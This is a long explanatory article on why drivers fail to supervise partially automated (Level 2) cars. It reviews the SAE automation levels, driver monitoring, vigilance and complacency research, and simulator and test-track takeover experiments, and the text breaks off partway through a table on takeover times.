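# Why drivers fail to monitor partially automated cars, and how the risk changes as robots spread

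## What a partially automated car leaves to its driver

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed for long stretches of road, while the person in the driver's seat watches the traffic and steps in when the automation fails. Carmakers sell it under names such as BlueCruise (Ford), Super Cruise (General Motors) and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) (Tesla). Despite some of these names, the person in that seat is still the driver and is responsible for where the car goes and anything it hits.

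Most systems combine two simpler functions. Adaptive cruise control holds the driver's chosen speed, slows to keep a set distance behind a slower vehicle, and accelerates again when the way is clear. Lane centering steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, describes both functions this way in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). A driver who uses adaptive cruise control alone still has to steer, and can hardly do that without looking at the road. Adding lane centering removes this last continuous task.

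The more ambitious systems do much more than follow a lane. According to Tesla's owner's manual, a car using *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* also turns at intersections, stops for traffic lights, drives through roundabouts and can park at the destination. Philip Koopman, who writes on the safety of automated vehicles, notes that people informally call such systems "Level 2+". But he explains in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that they still count as Level 2, because the manufacturer assigns responsibility for safety to a human supervisor.

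### Who watches the road, and who acts when something fails

The category of partially automated cars comes from J3016, a standard by the engineering body SAE International that sorts driving automation into six levels. For most purposes, two questions are enough to tell the levels apart.

| Level | SAE's name | Who watches the road? | Who must act when something fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver |
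| 1 | Driver assistance (steering or speed) | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation (steering and speed) | Driver | Driver, at once, with or without a warning |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | Driver, after the system requests it |
| 4 | High driving automation | System, within set conditions | System |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System, everywhere | System |

The largest step in the levels of driving automation is between Level 2 and Level 3. Up to Level 2, "you drive, you monitor," according to *Levels of Automation*, a one-page guide from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), a summary chart from the standards body SAE International, adds that this holds even when the driver's feet are off the pedals and they are not steering.

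At Level 3, the person may stop watching the road but must take over on request. The handover gives an inattentive driver some time to get ready, according to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021). A Level 4 system never relies on a person for safety, but it may still need one for convenience. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, gives the example of a car that drives itself safely within its area but needs someone at the wheel to reach a destination outside it.

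SAE assigns these roles according to a system's design, regardless of what people actually do. A driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control "still has the role of driver", according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A level therefore describes who is supposed to do what, and is a poor guide to how well the car drives itself. SAE's example of Level 3 is a feature for traffic jams, which may handle far fewer situations than a Level 2 system that can drive across a city. Koopman argues that an advanced Level 2 car can be indistinguishable in practice from a Level 4 robotaxi.

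Almost all the automation that private buyers can get is Level 2 or below. NHTSA lists Level 3 as not widely available to consumers and Levels 4 and 5 as not available to them at all, though driverless Level 4 taxis carry passengers in some cities. Mercedes-Benz celebrated reaching Level 3 before its German rivals but has recently moved back down the scale, according to *מרצדס מסבירה מדוע ההבטחה לנהיגה אוטונומית הקדימה את זמנה* (2026), on the Israeli motoring site icar. The company's next systems for the United States include a hands-on system for city streets and a hands-free one for highways. Both need a supervising driver, according to DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*.

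### The driver's remaining work

The driver of a Level 2 car must supervise the system and intervene as necessary, decide when to switch it on and off, and take over the whole driving task immediately whenever that is required. These duties come from SAE's list, which Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces.

The driver has to detect hazards, such as a stopped car, a cyclist or a ladder in the lane. This is the same work as in ordinary driving, except that the driver no longer needs the information to steer or brake from moment to moment.

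The driver also has to notice the system's errors, a task with no real counterpart in ordinary driving. A supervising driver who sees brake lights ahead has to work out whether the car is going to brake, whereas a manual driver would simply brake. If the system has missed the obstacle, the only sign may be that the car doesn't slow down, and the car gets closer to the obstacle while the driver waits to find out. Intervening early avoids this, but a driver who always does so gets little use out of the automation.

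Drivers also often have to judge by eye whether conditions fall within the system's operational design domain, the conditions it is built for. Koopman asks how faded lane paint can be before a camera stops detecting it, or how thick haze has to get before it counts as fog. An ordinary driver has no means of measuring either. Tesla warns that drivers may need to intervene on narrow roads with oncoming cars, in construction zones and at complex intersections. It also tells them never to assume they can predict where the system will stop or continue through an intersection, so it is hard to see how a driver could relax at some intersections and concentrate at others.

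Finally, the driver has to take over in time. Perception-response time, the interval between when a person could perceive a problem and when they start to respond, is a fraction of a second at best. Koopman puts it in the tens of seconds for complex situations that call for thought. At 70 mph, a driver who needs only three seconds to understand what is happening travels more than 90 metres before touching a control. Koopman argues that a car that swerves faster than an ordinary person can correct has a design defect, and that nobody should blame the driver for it.

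### Hands-on and hands-free systems

A hands-on system requires the driver to keep at least one hand on the wheel while the car steers. A hands-free system lets the driver take both hands off, usually on certain mapped highways, as long as they keep looking at the road. Both are Level 2, and the driver's duties are identical.

Ford's BlueCruise has both a hands-free and a hands-on mode. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, describes how they worked on the 2022 Mustang Mach-E in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The hands-free mode worked only on selected highways with separate entrance and exit ramps, and only up to 80 mph. If the driver pressed the accelerator to go faster, the car switched to the hands-on mode, which worked on any type of road and allowed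 cruising at up to 113 mph. Both modes needed visible lane markings on both sides.

The argument against hands-free operation is that it removes the driver's last physical link to the controls. In *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use*, a review for the British transport ministry, Carsten, Perrier and Jamson (2023) reason that having to steer promotes attention, and that a person with nothing to do on an uneventful road will look for stimulation elsewhere. When they wrote, international rules did not allow hands-free systems, and they knew of such systems only in North America. Regulators have since adopted GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), a proposal that lets approved systems operate without asking drivers to put their hands back on the wheel.

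### Takeover requests and silent failures

Sometimes a system detects that it cannot continue, perhaps because the lane markings have disappeared or something has blocked a camera. The car then issues a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume control. In a Tesla, a chime sounds and the display shows "Take over immediately". This kind of failure is easier to supervise because even an inattentive driver gets a prompt, though it may come late.

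A Level 2 system is allowed to fail silently, without prompting the driver. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, says in *Levels of Automation* that the driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning". Requiring a warning for every failure would be difficult, because a system can report only the faults it can detect. It can test for a blocked camera, but if its software misses a stopped truck or classifies the truck as part of a bridge, it detects no fault and gives no warning.

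A silent failure does not require a malfunction. Above 65 mph, the Mach-E's adaptive cruise control was designed not to slow for a stationary vehicle that the sensors had never registered as moving. Ford told the NTSB that this was because the sensors can misidentify signs, overpasses and bridge supports as stopped vehicles at long range, and braking hard for no reason endangers the traffic behind. The trade-off is defensible, but the owner's manual did not specifically mention this limitation. A driver could therefore watch the car slow smoothly behind moving traffic for months and have no reason to expect it to behave differently behind a stopped car.

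### How a car infers attention

Because the design depends on an attentive driver, most systems check for one. The sensors and software that do this, called the driver monitoring system, measure one or more of three things.

- **Steering force.** A sensor in the steering system registers the small twisting force, or torque, that a resting hand applies to the wheel. Tesla's Autopilot once relied on this alone, as IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* notes. The method reveals nothing about where the driver is looking, and Koopman reports that people have fooled it with purpose-made devices and found objects.
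- **Touch.** Sensors in the rim of the wheel can detect contact without any twisting force. This spares drivers from tugging at the wheel to prove they are there, but it has the same blind spot.
- **Gaze and head position.** A camera facing the driver tracks the eyes or the head, and software works out whether the driver is looking at the road. Hands-free systems depend on this.

Cars often combine these methods. Tesla now uses a cabin camera and prompts the driver to apply slight force to the wheel when the camera lacks a clear view of the driver's hands and arms.

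A camera measures a driver's attention better than a torque sensor does, but it tracks only the eyes. UNECE, the United Nations body that writes vehicle rules for much of the world, acknowledges in the introduction to *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) that current monitoring cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement", which is when a driver faces the road while thinking about something else. Cameras can also miss visual distraction. The NTSB found that Ford's system did not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held up in the same line of sight.

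When the monitoring system classifies the driver as inattentive, the car gives an attention reminder and then escalates. In the Mach-E, this sequence began after the driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, during which a car at 80 mph travels about 180 metres. The first reminder was a message on the instrument panel, with a chime unless the driver was already looking at the panel. If the driver's eyes stayed off the road, the car added a continuous sound and a vibration or other touch signal, and finally braked to about 6 mph or a complete stop. The five-second timer restarted whenever the camera registered a look at the road, even one lasting 0.2 seconds, so a driver could in principle spend about 96 percent of the time looking elsewhere without triggering a reminder.

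Many cars also have a lockout, which stops the driver from using the system. A Tesla driver who ignores repeated warnings loses Autopilot for the rest of the drive. If the driver does not resume steering, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. Tesla suspends Autopilot for a week after five such "strikeouts", but removes each one after three and a half days without another.

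### Automatic emergency braking

People often discuss partial automation together with automatic emergency braking, which shares some of its sensors, but the two make very different demands on the driver. Automatic emergency braking monitors the road ahead and applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted enough. Otherwise it does nothing the driver would notice. SAE excludes it from its definition of driving automation because a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role.

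When emergency braking fails to act, the driver is in roughly the same position as a driver without it, with hands on the wheel and ideally eyes on the road. But a driver who has to take over when partial automation fails may have done very little for the past hour. We can therefore infer little about partial automation from evidence that emergency braking prevents crashes, even when both come in the same package of options.

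The driver also cannot count on emergency braking to catch what the partial automation misses. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current emergency braking systems that combine radar and camera data to detect a stationary vehicle with enough certainty to brake for it at high speed in the dark. Mach-E drivers could also keep using BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off.

### The problem of the thousandth stop sign

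Koopman describes a hypothetical car that stops at stop signs by itself. If it stopped at only half of them, its driver would keep a foot over the brake at every sign or give up on the feature. But if it had stopped correctly at 999 signs in a row, Koopman finds it hard to believe that any driver would be ready when it ran the thousandth. By this argument, drivers can become less attentive as the system improves, so the car's overall safety depends on whether the failure rate falls faster than the share of failures that drivers miss rises.

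Whether a driver with little to do can be relied on to catch a failure that almost never happens is an empirical question. If drivers usually catch it, a second empirical question is how many crashes still happen when millions of people are monitoring their cars.

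## Laboratory research on monitoring reliable machines

Psychologists were studying people who watch for rare events decades before cars could steer themselves. Their experiments test the reasons why a driver might miss a failure, but they mostly used dials, lights and simple flight simulators, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often drivers will miss one.

### The clock test

In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published the experiment that founded the field. Military personnel watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours in small steps, one per second. A dozen times every half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the observer had to press a key. Observers caught about 85 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and under 75 percent in each half hour after that. Researchers call this decline with time on task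 the vigilance decrement.

Other laboratories found the same pattern at different levels of performance. A historical review, *The vigilance decrement* (2025), reproduces three curves from tasks with about 30 signals an hour. One fell from roughly 85 percent to 75, and the other two from around 70 percent to just over 50.

Despite these losses, Mackworth's observers still caught more than seven in ten signals at the end of a dull two-hour watch. A telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the loss. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that systems that rely on telling their supervisors to pay attention may not work well.

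There are two main rival explanations. According to resource theory, watching is hard mental work that uses up a limited supply of attention faster than it recovers. In the understimulation account, whose versions include "mindlessness" and "mind-wandering", the task is too dull to hold attention, so it drifts to something else.

A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies by See and colleagues supports resource theory, since it found a larger decrement in more demanding tasks. The telephone call fits understimulation better, because answering a phone provides little rest. Other results fit both theories. When Jenkins interrupted observers for 30 seconds every five minutes in a 1958 experiment, their performance declined much less, perhaps because the interruptions let them recover or perhaps because they relieved the monotony.

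The disagreement matters for design because an exhausted driver needs less to do, while an understimulated one needs more. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that each theory is partly right and that several causes often operate at once. Specifically human boredom is unlikely to explain the decrement fully, since jumping spiders also show one within about twelve minutes, and caffeine reduces it.

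### Why rare failures are harder to catch

Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, separates two reasons for missing a signal. Sensitivity (d′) is how well the observer can tell signals from everything else. The criterion is how strong the evidence must be before the observer responds. A stricter criterion leads to fewer false alarms but more missed signals.

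Take a driver who sees stopped traffic ahead and cannot yet tell whether the car will brake. Let p be the probability of a failure in situations of this kind. Intervening is worthwhile when the expected loss from doing nothing exceeds the expected loss from intervening needlessly:

p × (likelihood of this evidence if the system has failed) × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (likelihood of this evidence if it has not) × (cost of a needless intervention)

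Rearranging gives the optimal criterion, β. The driver should act only if the evidence is at least β times as likely under a failure as under normal operation, where

β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a needless intervention)/(cost of a miss)

The first factor is 99 when p is 1 in 100 and 9,999 when p is 1 in 10,000. If the machine improves a hundredfold and the costs stay the same, a perfectly rational supervisor should therefore demand about a hundred times stronger evidence before stepping in.

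The example below illustrates the effect on misses. It assumes that the evidence is normally distributed and that d′ is 3, a fairly clear signal. The costs are invented.

| Failure probability | Needless interventions that cost as much as one miss | Optimal criterion β | Failures missed | Normal situations in which the driver intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.99 | 7% | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 51% | 0.1% |
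| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.1% | 51% |

With the cost ratio held at 100, the better machine has a supervisor who misses half of its failures instead of one in fifteen. The supervisor is no lazier and sees no worse. (Total misses still fall, though by much less than a hundredfold.)

If a driver counts a crash as a million times worse than needless braking, the optimal supervisor catches nearly every failure, but only by intervening in about half of all normal situations. Misses are therefore avoidable even when failures are rare, but unless something makes failures easier to recognise, avoiding them means repeatedly overriding a machine that is working.

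Real observers respond to rarity in roughly this direction. In a 1969 experiment, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of displays containing a target from 2 to 36 percent, and both correct detections and false alarms rose as targets became more common. Craig analysed 30 published studies in 1978 and argued that people begin a watch expecting too many signals, then respond less often to match the true rate. On this account, part of the vigilance decrement comes from people learning that signals are rare. A driver could learn the same thing over months of uneventful trips.

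The calculation also assumes that the supervisor is looking. In 1963, Jerison and Pickett stressed the observer's decisions about whether to attend to the display. Somebody who has looked away produces neither detections nor false alarms, and in the data this can resemble a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. Researchers still disagree about how much lapses, a stricter criterion and lower sensitivity each contribute to the decrement. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani found evidence for all three. But when other researchers applied the method to a much larger data set, they found evidence for lapses and none for reduced sensitivity. Lapses are probably the worst of the three for a driver, because someone who isn't looking will miss even an obvious hazard.

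### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) drew partly on vigilance research for the argument about design in *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge wrote that designers automate because they think people are unreliable, and then leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The remaining tasks are to watch the automation and to take over when it fails, and automation makes both harder.

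Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, argued that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can take over, but then someone has to notice when it stops working. Requiring operators to keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task" when a plant uses a computer because it decides faster and uses more information than a person, since no person can check those decisions as they happen.

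Taking over from an automated system is difficult because manual skill decays without practice, while an emergency requires more skill than usual. The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to act at once has very little information to go on.

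Automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously". She did not think a human backup was any use for failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning. She argued that the automatic response to such failures has to be reliable, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot achieve this and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The last irony she described was that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

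This reasoning is based mostly on experience with industrial plants, and some parts of it apply to cars better than others. "Impossible" is too strong even for Mackworth's observers. An attentive driver can often see a stopped truck better than the car can, so the point about checking a superior decision-maker applies only in part. Most owners still drive manually some of the time, which should slow the loss of skill. But the argument about time is stronger for cars than for many plants, where an operator may have several minutes to work out what is wrong.

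*The ironies of human factors* (2025) starts from Bainbridge's work and argues that the human factors specialists who followed her tend to treat variation in how people perform as a liability to eliminate or control, even though few of their own solutions would work without people's ability to adapt. Applied to cars, this means the driver whose attention drifts on a quiet highway is also the only part of the system that can improvise.

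### The complacency experiment

Bainbridge claimed that operators will not monitor automation effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested a version of this claim on 40 people in two experiments with a simple flight simulator.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the main experiment in detail. Twenty-four adults did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and supervised an automated system that monitored four gauges. In every ten-minute block, 16 gauge readings drifted out of position. Usually the automation detected this, turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it failed to,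 there was no warning and a green "OK" light stayed on despite the fault. The participant then had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

The researchers varied how consistent the automation was. For some participants, it caught the same number of the 16 faults in every block, either 14 (87.5 percent) or 9 (56.25 percent). For the others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

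Detection rates were similar in the first block and then diverged. After the fourth block, participants with variable-reliability automation caught more than 80 percent of its failures. The detection rate for those with constant-reliability automation stayed at about a third on average. The gap was statistically significant in all eleven blocks after the first. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off, so that every fault needed a human response. The constant-reliability group then improved but still detected fewer faults than the other group.

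In the second experiment, monitoring the gauges was the participants' only task. They detected failures very well, and it no longer mattered whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. The poor monitoring, which Parasuraman and colleagues called automation-induced complacency, appeared only when people had something else to do. This suggests that drivers are more likely to miss a failure if they pick up a phone than if they only watch the road.

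When the automation's reliability stayed constant, its level made no significant difference to how well people monitored it. People whose automation missed nearly half of all faults did about as badly as people whose automation missed one in eight. This is evidence against the intuition that a machine which fails half the time will at least keep its supervisor alert, but it is weak evidence, because 24 people divided into four subgroups give little chance of detecting a modest difference. The experiment also did not test very high reliability, since even the better automation failed twice every ten minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could still limit performance at 99 percent reliability or more.

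In another flight simulation, the automation failed only once. Participants with three tasks were worse at catching that failure than at catching engine faults when they monitored the engine without automation. More participants caught the failure in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten.

### Two objections to "complacency"

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki object that a missed failure does not prove poor monitoring. People can't give their full attention to other work while watching a gauge, so the best strategy may be to check a reliable machine only occasionally, even though they will sometimes miss a failure. In the experiment above, faults cleared after ten seconds, so a participant who checked the gauges every 30 seconds would catch only a third of them. Whether that is too seldom depends on what else the participant had to do and how serious a miss would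 be.

The instructions strengthen this objection. The researchers told participants that the automation was imperfect and needed supervision, but also that they should focus on the tracking and fuel tasks because the gauges would be automated. Participants may have neglected the gauges partly because they were following instructions.

However, everyone got the same instructions, and the variable-reliability group caught far more failures without doing significantly worse at tracking or fuel management. The constant-reliability group could apparently have monitored much better with little loss on the other two tasks.

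To establish their case, Moray and Inagaki would need to work out the optimal checking rate for a particular task and show that people meet it. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to do this for this kind of simulation. In the model, the best checking strategy did not depend on the automation's reliability. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, which suggests complacency. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so. I think these results favour neither side, though they depend on how heavily the model penalizes each error. Driving would need its own model, and it would be hard to argue that a long look at a phone is optimal when a miss could kill the driver.

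Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, object to the concept of complacency itself, arguing that it only renames what needs explaining. An investigator attributes an operator's failure to check to complacency, and the evidence for the complacency is that same failure. The coding manual for NASA's aviation incident reports, quoted by Parasuraman and colleagues, has a similar problem. It defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance", which explains one unmeasured state by another.

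This criticism applies only partly to the 1993 experiment, because it links poor detection to something the researchers controlled, the consistency of the automation. But the experiment does not show that consistent automation impairs detection through a state of mind called complacency. Defenders of the concept could show this by measuring complacency separately, in advance, and using it to predict who will miss failures. Dekker and Hollnagel would need to show that more specific measurements, such as where people look and how often, explain the misses just as well without it. People missed the failures whichever explanation is right, but the explanation affects the choice of remedy. Calling a driver complacent encourages others to respond with a lecture, which did not help Mackworth's observers.

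### Out of the loop

A supervisor must notice a failure and then take over. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied the takeover, and in effect tested Bainbridge's claim that a passive operator lacks an up-to-date picture of the situation. Their participants worked on a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions. According to a summary by MITRE, a US research organisation, the five conditions ranged from no automation to full automation. In the three intermediate conditions, the system suggested an option, decided with the human's agreement, or decided and acted unless the human vetoed it.

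When the expert system failed, people with a poorer understanding of the situation took longer to make decisions. Leaving people more control reduced the problem. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, since people understand a situation better when they have to decide something about it than when they only watch. If so, a driver can look at the road the whole time and still be out of the loop. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that, in a different control task, people recovered less well from automation failures when they had not been carrying out the task themselves.

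Single experiments of this kind often disagree, so Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 of them in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked the conditions within each experiment from less to more automation and calculated how consistently performance rose or fell with that ranking, on a scale from −1 to +1. More automation went with better performance while everything worked (+0.51, from 16 experiments), but with worse performance when people had to resume the task after a breakdown (−0.34, from nine). It also went with poorer awareness of the situation (−0.29, from eleven). These numbers measure how consistent the direction of each change was, not how large the change was.

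The trade-off looked much steeper when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. Among six experiments that crossed this boundary, the figure for routine performance was +0.68. The figure for taking over was −0.90, but it comes from only two experiments, because the other four did not measure a return to manual control. The result has become an appealing argument against Level 2, since partial driving automation chooses and carries out actions, while a collision warning only analyses information. This is a reasonable hypothesis about cars, but it has little support so far.

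Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces. They hold that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers should study the real setting and generalise from there. That may go too far, but most participants in the 18 experiments were students doing unfamiliar tasks.

### From dials to roads

Failures in laboratory experiments are far too frequent to represent those of a good partially automated car. Mackworth's observers had about 24 signals an hour, and participants in the complacency experiment had between 12 and 42 automation failures an hour, while a driver may go months without a dangerous failure. A two-hour session cannot reproduce the effect of those months on a driver's expectations, and extrapolating from the laboratory curves to such rare failures is guesswork.

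Other differences could make drivers better monitors than laboratory participants. A road is more interesting than a blank dial, drivers have years of practice at reading it, and their lives are at stake. But drivers may have only two or three seconds to notice a hazard and steer around it, whereas participants had ten to notice a drifting gauge. Experimenters also assign the competing tasks, so the experiments cannot measure how often drivers will choose to pick up a phone.

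Studies of partially automated driving have produced mixed results. Vasta and Biondi (2025) report in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* that some studies found automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the system on, but other studies did not consistently replicate this.

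## Experiments with drivers in simulators and on test tracks

In a driving simulator or on a closed test track, researchers can stage a failure at a chosen moment and record how the driver responds. These experiments confirm part of what laboratory studies suggested, since people detect fewer hazards as an automated drive goes on. Some drivers also look straight at an obstacle and let the car hit it, so keeping drivers' eyes on the road is not enough to prevent these crashes.

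### Detecting hazards over a 40-minute drive

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, had people supervise a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watch for hazards on the road. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly. Their detection rate had fallen by 30 percent by the end, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018). They also rated the work as demanding and distressing.

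The same researchers then tested 60 licensed drivers, with an average age of about 20, to find out whether overload or boredom caused the decline. The simulated car drove at 60 mph through fog on a straight road, past other cars waiting at intersections. About one waiting car in 19 stuck out 38 cm into the driver's lane, and the driver had to press a button when they spotted it. Each waiting car was visible for a third of a second. One appeared every two seconds for half of the drivers and every four seconds for the rest. For some drivers the cars alternated between left and right, while for others the side was random.

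The detection rate fell over the drive, mostly between the first and second ten-minute periods. Drivers also detected fewer hazards when cars appeared more often or on an unpredictable side. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton took this as support for the overload explanation, because bored drivers should have done better with more to do. Resource theory also predicts that performance will decline faster in harder conditions, but the decline was not significantly faster.

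In Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), DeLucia concludes that the difficulty of monitoring over time "extends to monitoring an automated car". That is plausible, but the task was more like Mackworth's clock test than highway driving. Drivers in the faster condition had to judge 1,200 cars in 40 minutes from glimpses. A task this busy could easily overload people, so it is weak evidence about whether a driver on an empty highway is overloaded or bored. Cabrall et al. (2016) found little overlap between classic vigilance tasks and the tasks in published driving experiments. They also found major differences between simulator and on-road experiments.

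Part of the decline may also be an artefact of the training. One car in ten was dangerous in the practice drive, so drivers probably started by expecting too many hazards and then adjusted. This would explain why their false alarms also fell, but not why they got worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones.

People miss hazards when they drive manually too, so studies of automation need manual driving as a baseline. In *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2024), drivers' performance deteriorated more over 40 minutes when the car was automated than when they drove manually, although overall detection did not differ significantly between the two modes.

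Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016), however, found that how long people had looked away made no difference to how often or how quickly they detected imminent hazards. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, they gave people visual tasks of various lengths and then showed them a road scene. An obvious danger straight ahead seems to capture attention by itself. But the scene appeared only after the task, so the result does not cover a hazard that develops while the driver is still looking down.

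### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues published three experiments with 106 Volvo employees on a Swedish test track. The participants supervised a Volvo that steered itself almost flawlessly behind a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around a stationary obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag, leaving the driver about three seconds to respond. The obstacle had been briefly visible from a bend about eight seconds earlier.

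In the first experiment, 30 drivers got brief instructions to supervise and no attention reminders. More than a third looked away from the road for over eight seconds at least once, and the longest glance away lasted almost 40 seconds. One driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Nobody crashed, because the car braked by itself at the last moment, but only one driver had started steering before the car braked.

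The other 76 drivers received attention reminders and fuller instructions, and this time the car neither braked nor warned them. The reminders worked well at keeping their eyes on the road, and in the second experiment nobody looked away for more than eight seconds. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the obstacle.

Sixty of these drivers were explicitly told in a half-hour training session that the system did not detect objects on the road, and 16 of them still crashed. Half of the 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of those 30 crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who could take their hands off. The groups were too small to rule out a useful effect from requiring hands on the wheel. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 16 percentage points in the crash rate to an increase of about 29.

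In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used video of these 76 drivers to time each step of their response. The drivers who crashed were generally later at every step, from the first sign of surprise to touching the wheel, steering and braking. Some never touched the wheel. Requiring hands on the wheel did not speed up the response. But in a more recent experiment by Hussain and colleagues, drivers reacted faster to silent failures with their hands on the wheel than with them off, so it remains unclear whether holding the wheel helps.

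Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to an expectation mismatch, in which the driver sees the obstacle but expects the car to deal with it, and realizes too late that it won't. One participant who hit the garbage bag said, "I thought the car would steer away from the bag." According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 95 percent of those who crashed reported afterwards that they had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise. Half an hour of smooth driving had apparently shaped their expectations more than the training had.

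Drivers who crashed also reported having trusted the car more to handle the situation, averaging 6.2 on a seven-point scale against 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. These ratings are weaker evidence than they seem because drivers gave them after the event, and those who had just hit a garbage bag may have used trust to explain the crash.

Inattention also played a larger part than the summary "eyes on the threat" suggests. The five drivers who crashed in the second experiment all watched the road throughout the last five seconds, but in the third experiment, 38 percent of those who crashed glanced away during that time, compared with 7 percent of those who did not crash. A later analysis found that 70 percent of the drivers who crashed had shown low visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour. These findings are compatible with the expectation account, because misplaced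 trust could cause both the glances away and the late response, but they make it harder to say how many drivers would have crashed with perfect visual attention.

None of the three experiments included manual driving, so they also do not show how many drivers would have hit the bag without automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at a lower speed. In that study, 48 regular drivers travelled along a simulated city street at 30 mph, both manually and with hands-off partial automation. In each drive, pedestrians approached the road and oncoming cars prepared to turn across it, but only some of these hazards developed.

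In five of the six events, drivers first looked at the hazard about equally early whether they were driving manually or supervising the automation. In the sixth, they looked earlier with automation. But when the hazard developed, they reacted between 0.6 and 1 second later with automation. When a pedestrian approached from the left, manual drivers typically began to brake or steer about half a second before the situation became critical, and supervising drivers about half a second after. Manual drivers were also more likely to respond to pedestrians who stayed on the pavement.

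These results support the claim that seeing a hazard is not enough. However, Lee and colleagues had told their participants that the system could not detect any hazards, so mistaken trust in the car probably doesn't explain the whole delay. Drivers with their hands and feet away from the controls have further to move. Lee and colleagues had also told participants to keep the automation on as much as possible, which gave them a reason to wait until they were sure. Drivers on real roads have a similar reason if they find it annoying to switch the system back on.

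### How long a takeover takes

Most takeover experiments test something close to Level 3 automation, so their results don't apply directly to Level 2. A Level 2 driver may respond faster, because they should already be watching the road, but may respond more slowly to a silent failure, because without an alarm they must first notice that something is wrong.

In *"Take over!"*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) tested 32 BMW employees in a simulator. The car drove itself along a freeway at 120 km/h while the drivers worked on a distracting visual task. The researchers had told them the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it issued a takeover request. Then the vehicle ahead swerved, revealing a crash in their lane, and an alarm sounded either five or seven seconds before they would reach it. A second group drove the same route manually and got no alarm. The results below are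 averages for the 28 automated and 13 manual drivers kept in the analysis.

| | 5 seconds to the crash site | 7 seconds to the crash site |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking after the alarm | 2.1 s | 3.1 s |
| First deliberate steering after the alarm | 2.3 s | 3.7 s |
| Peak acceleration, after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration, manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

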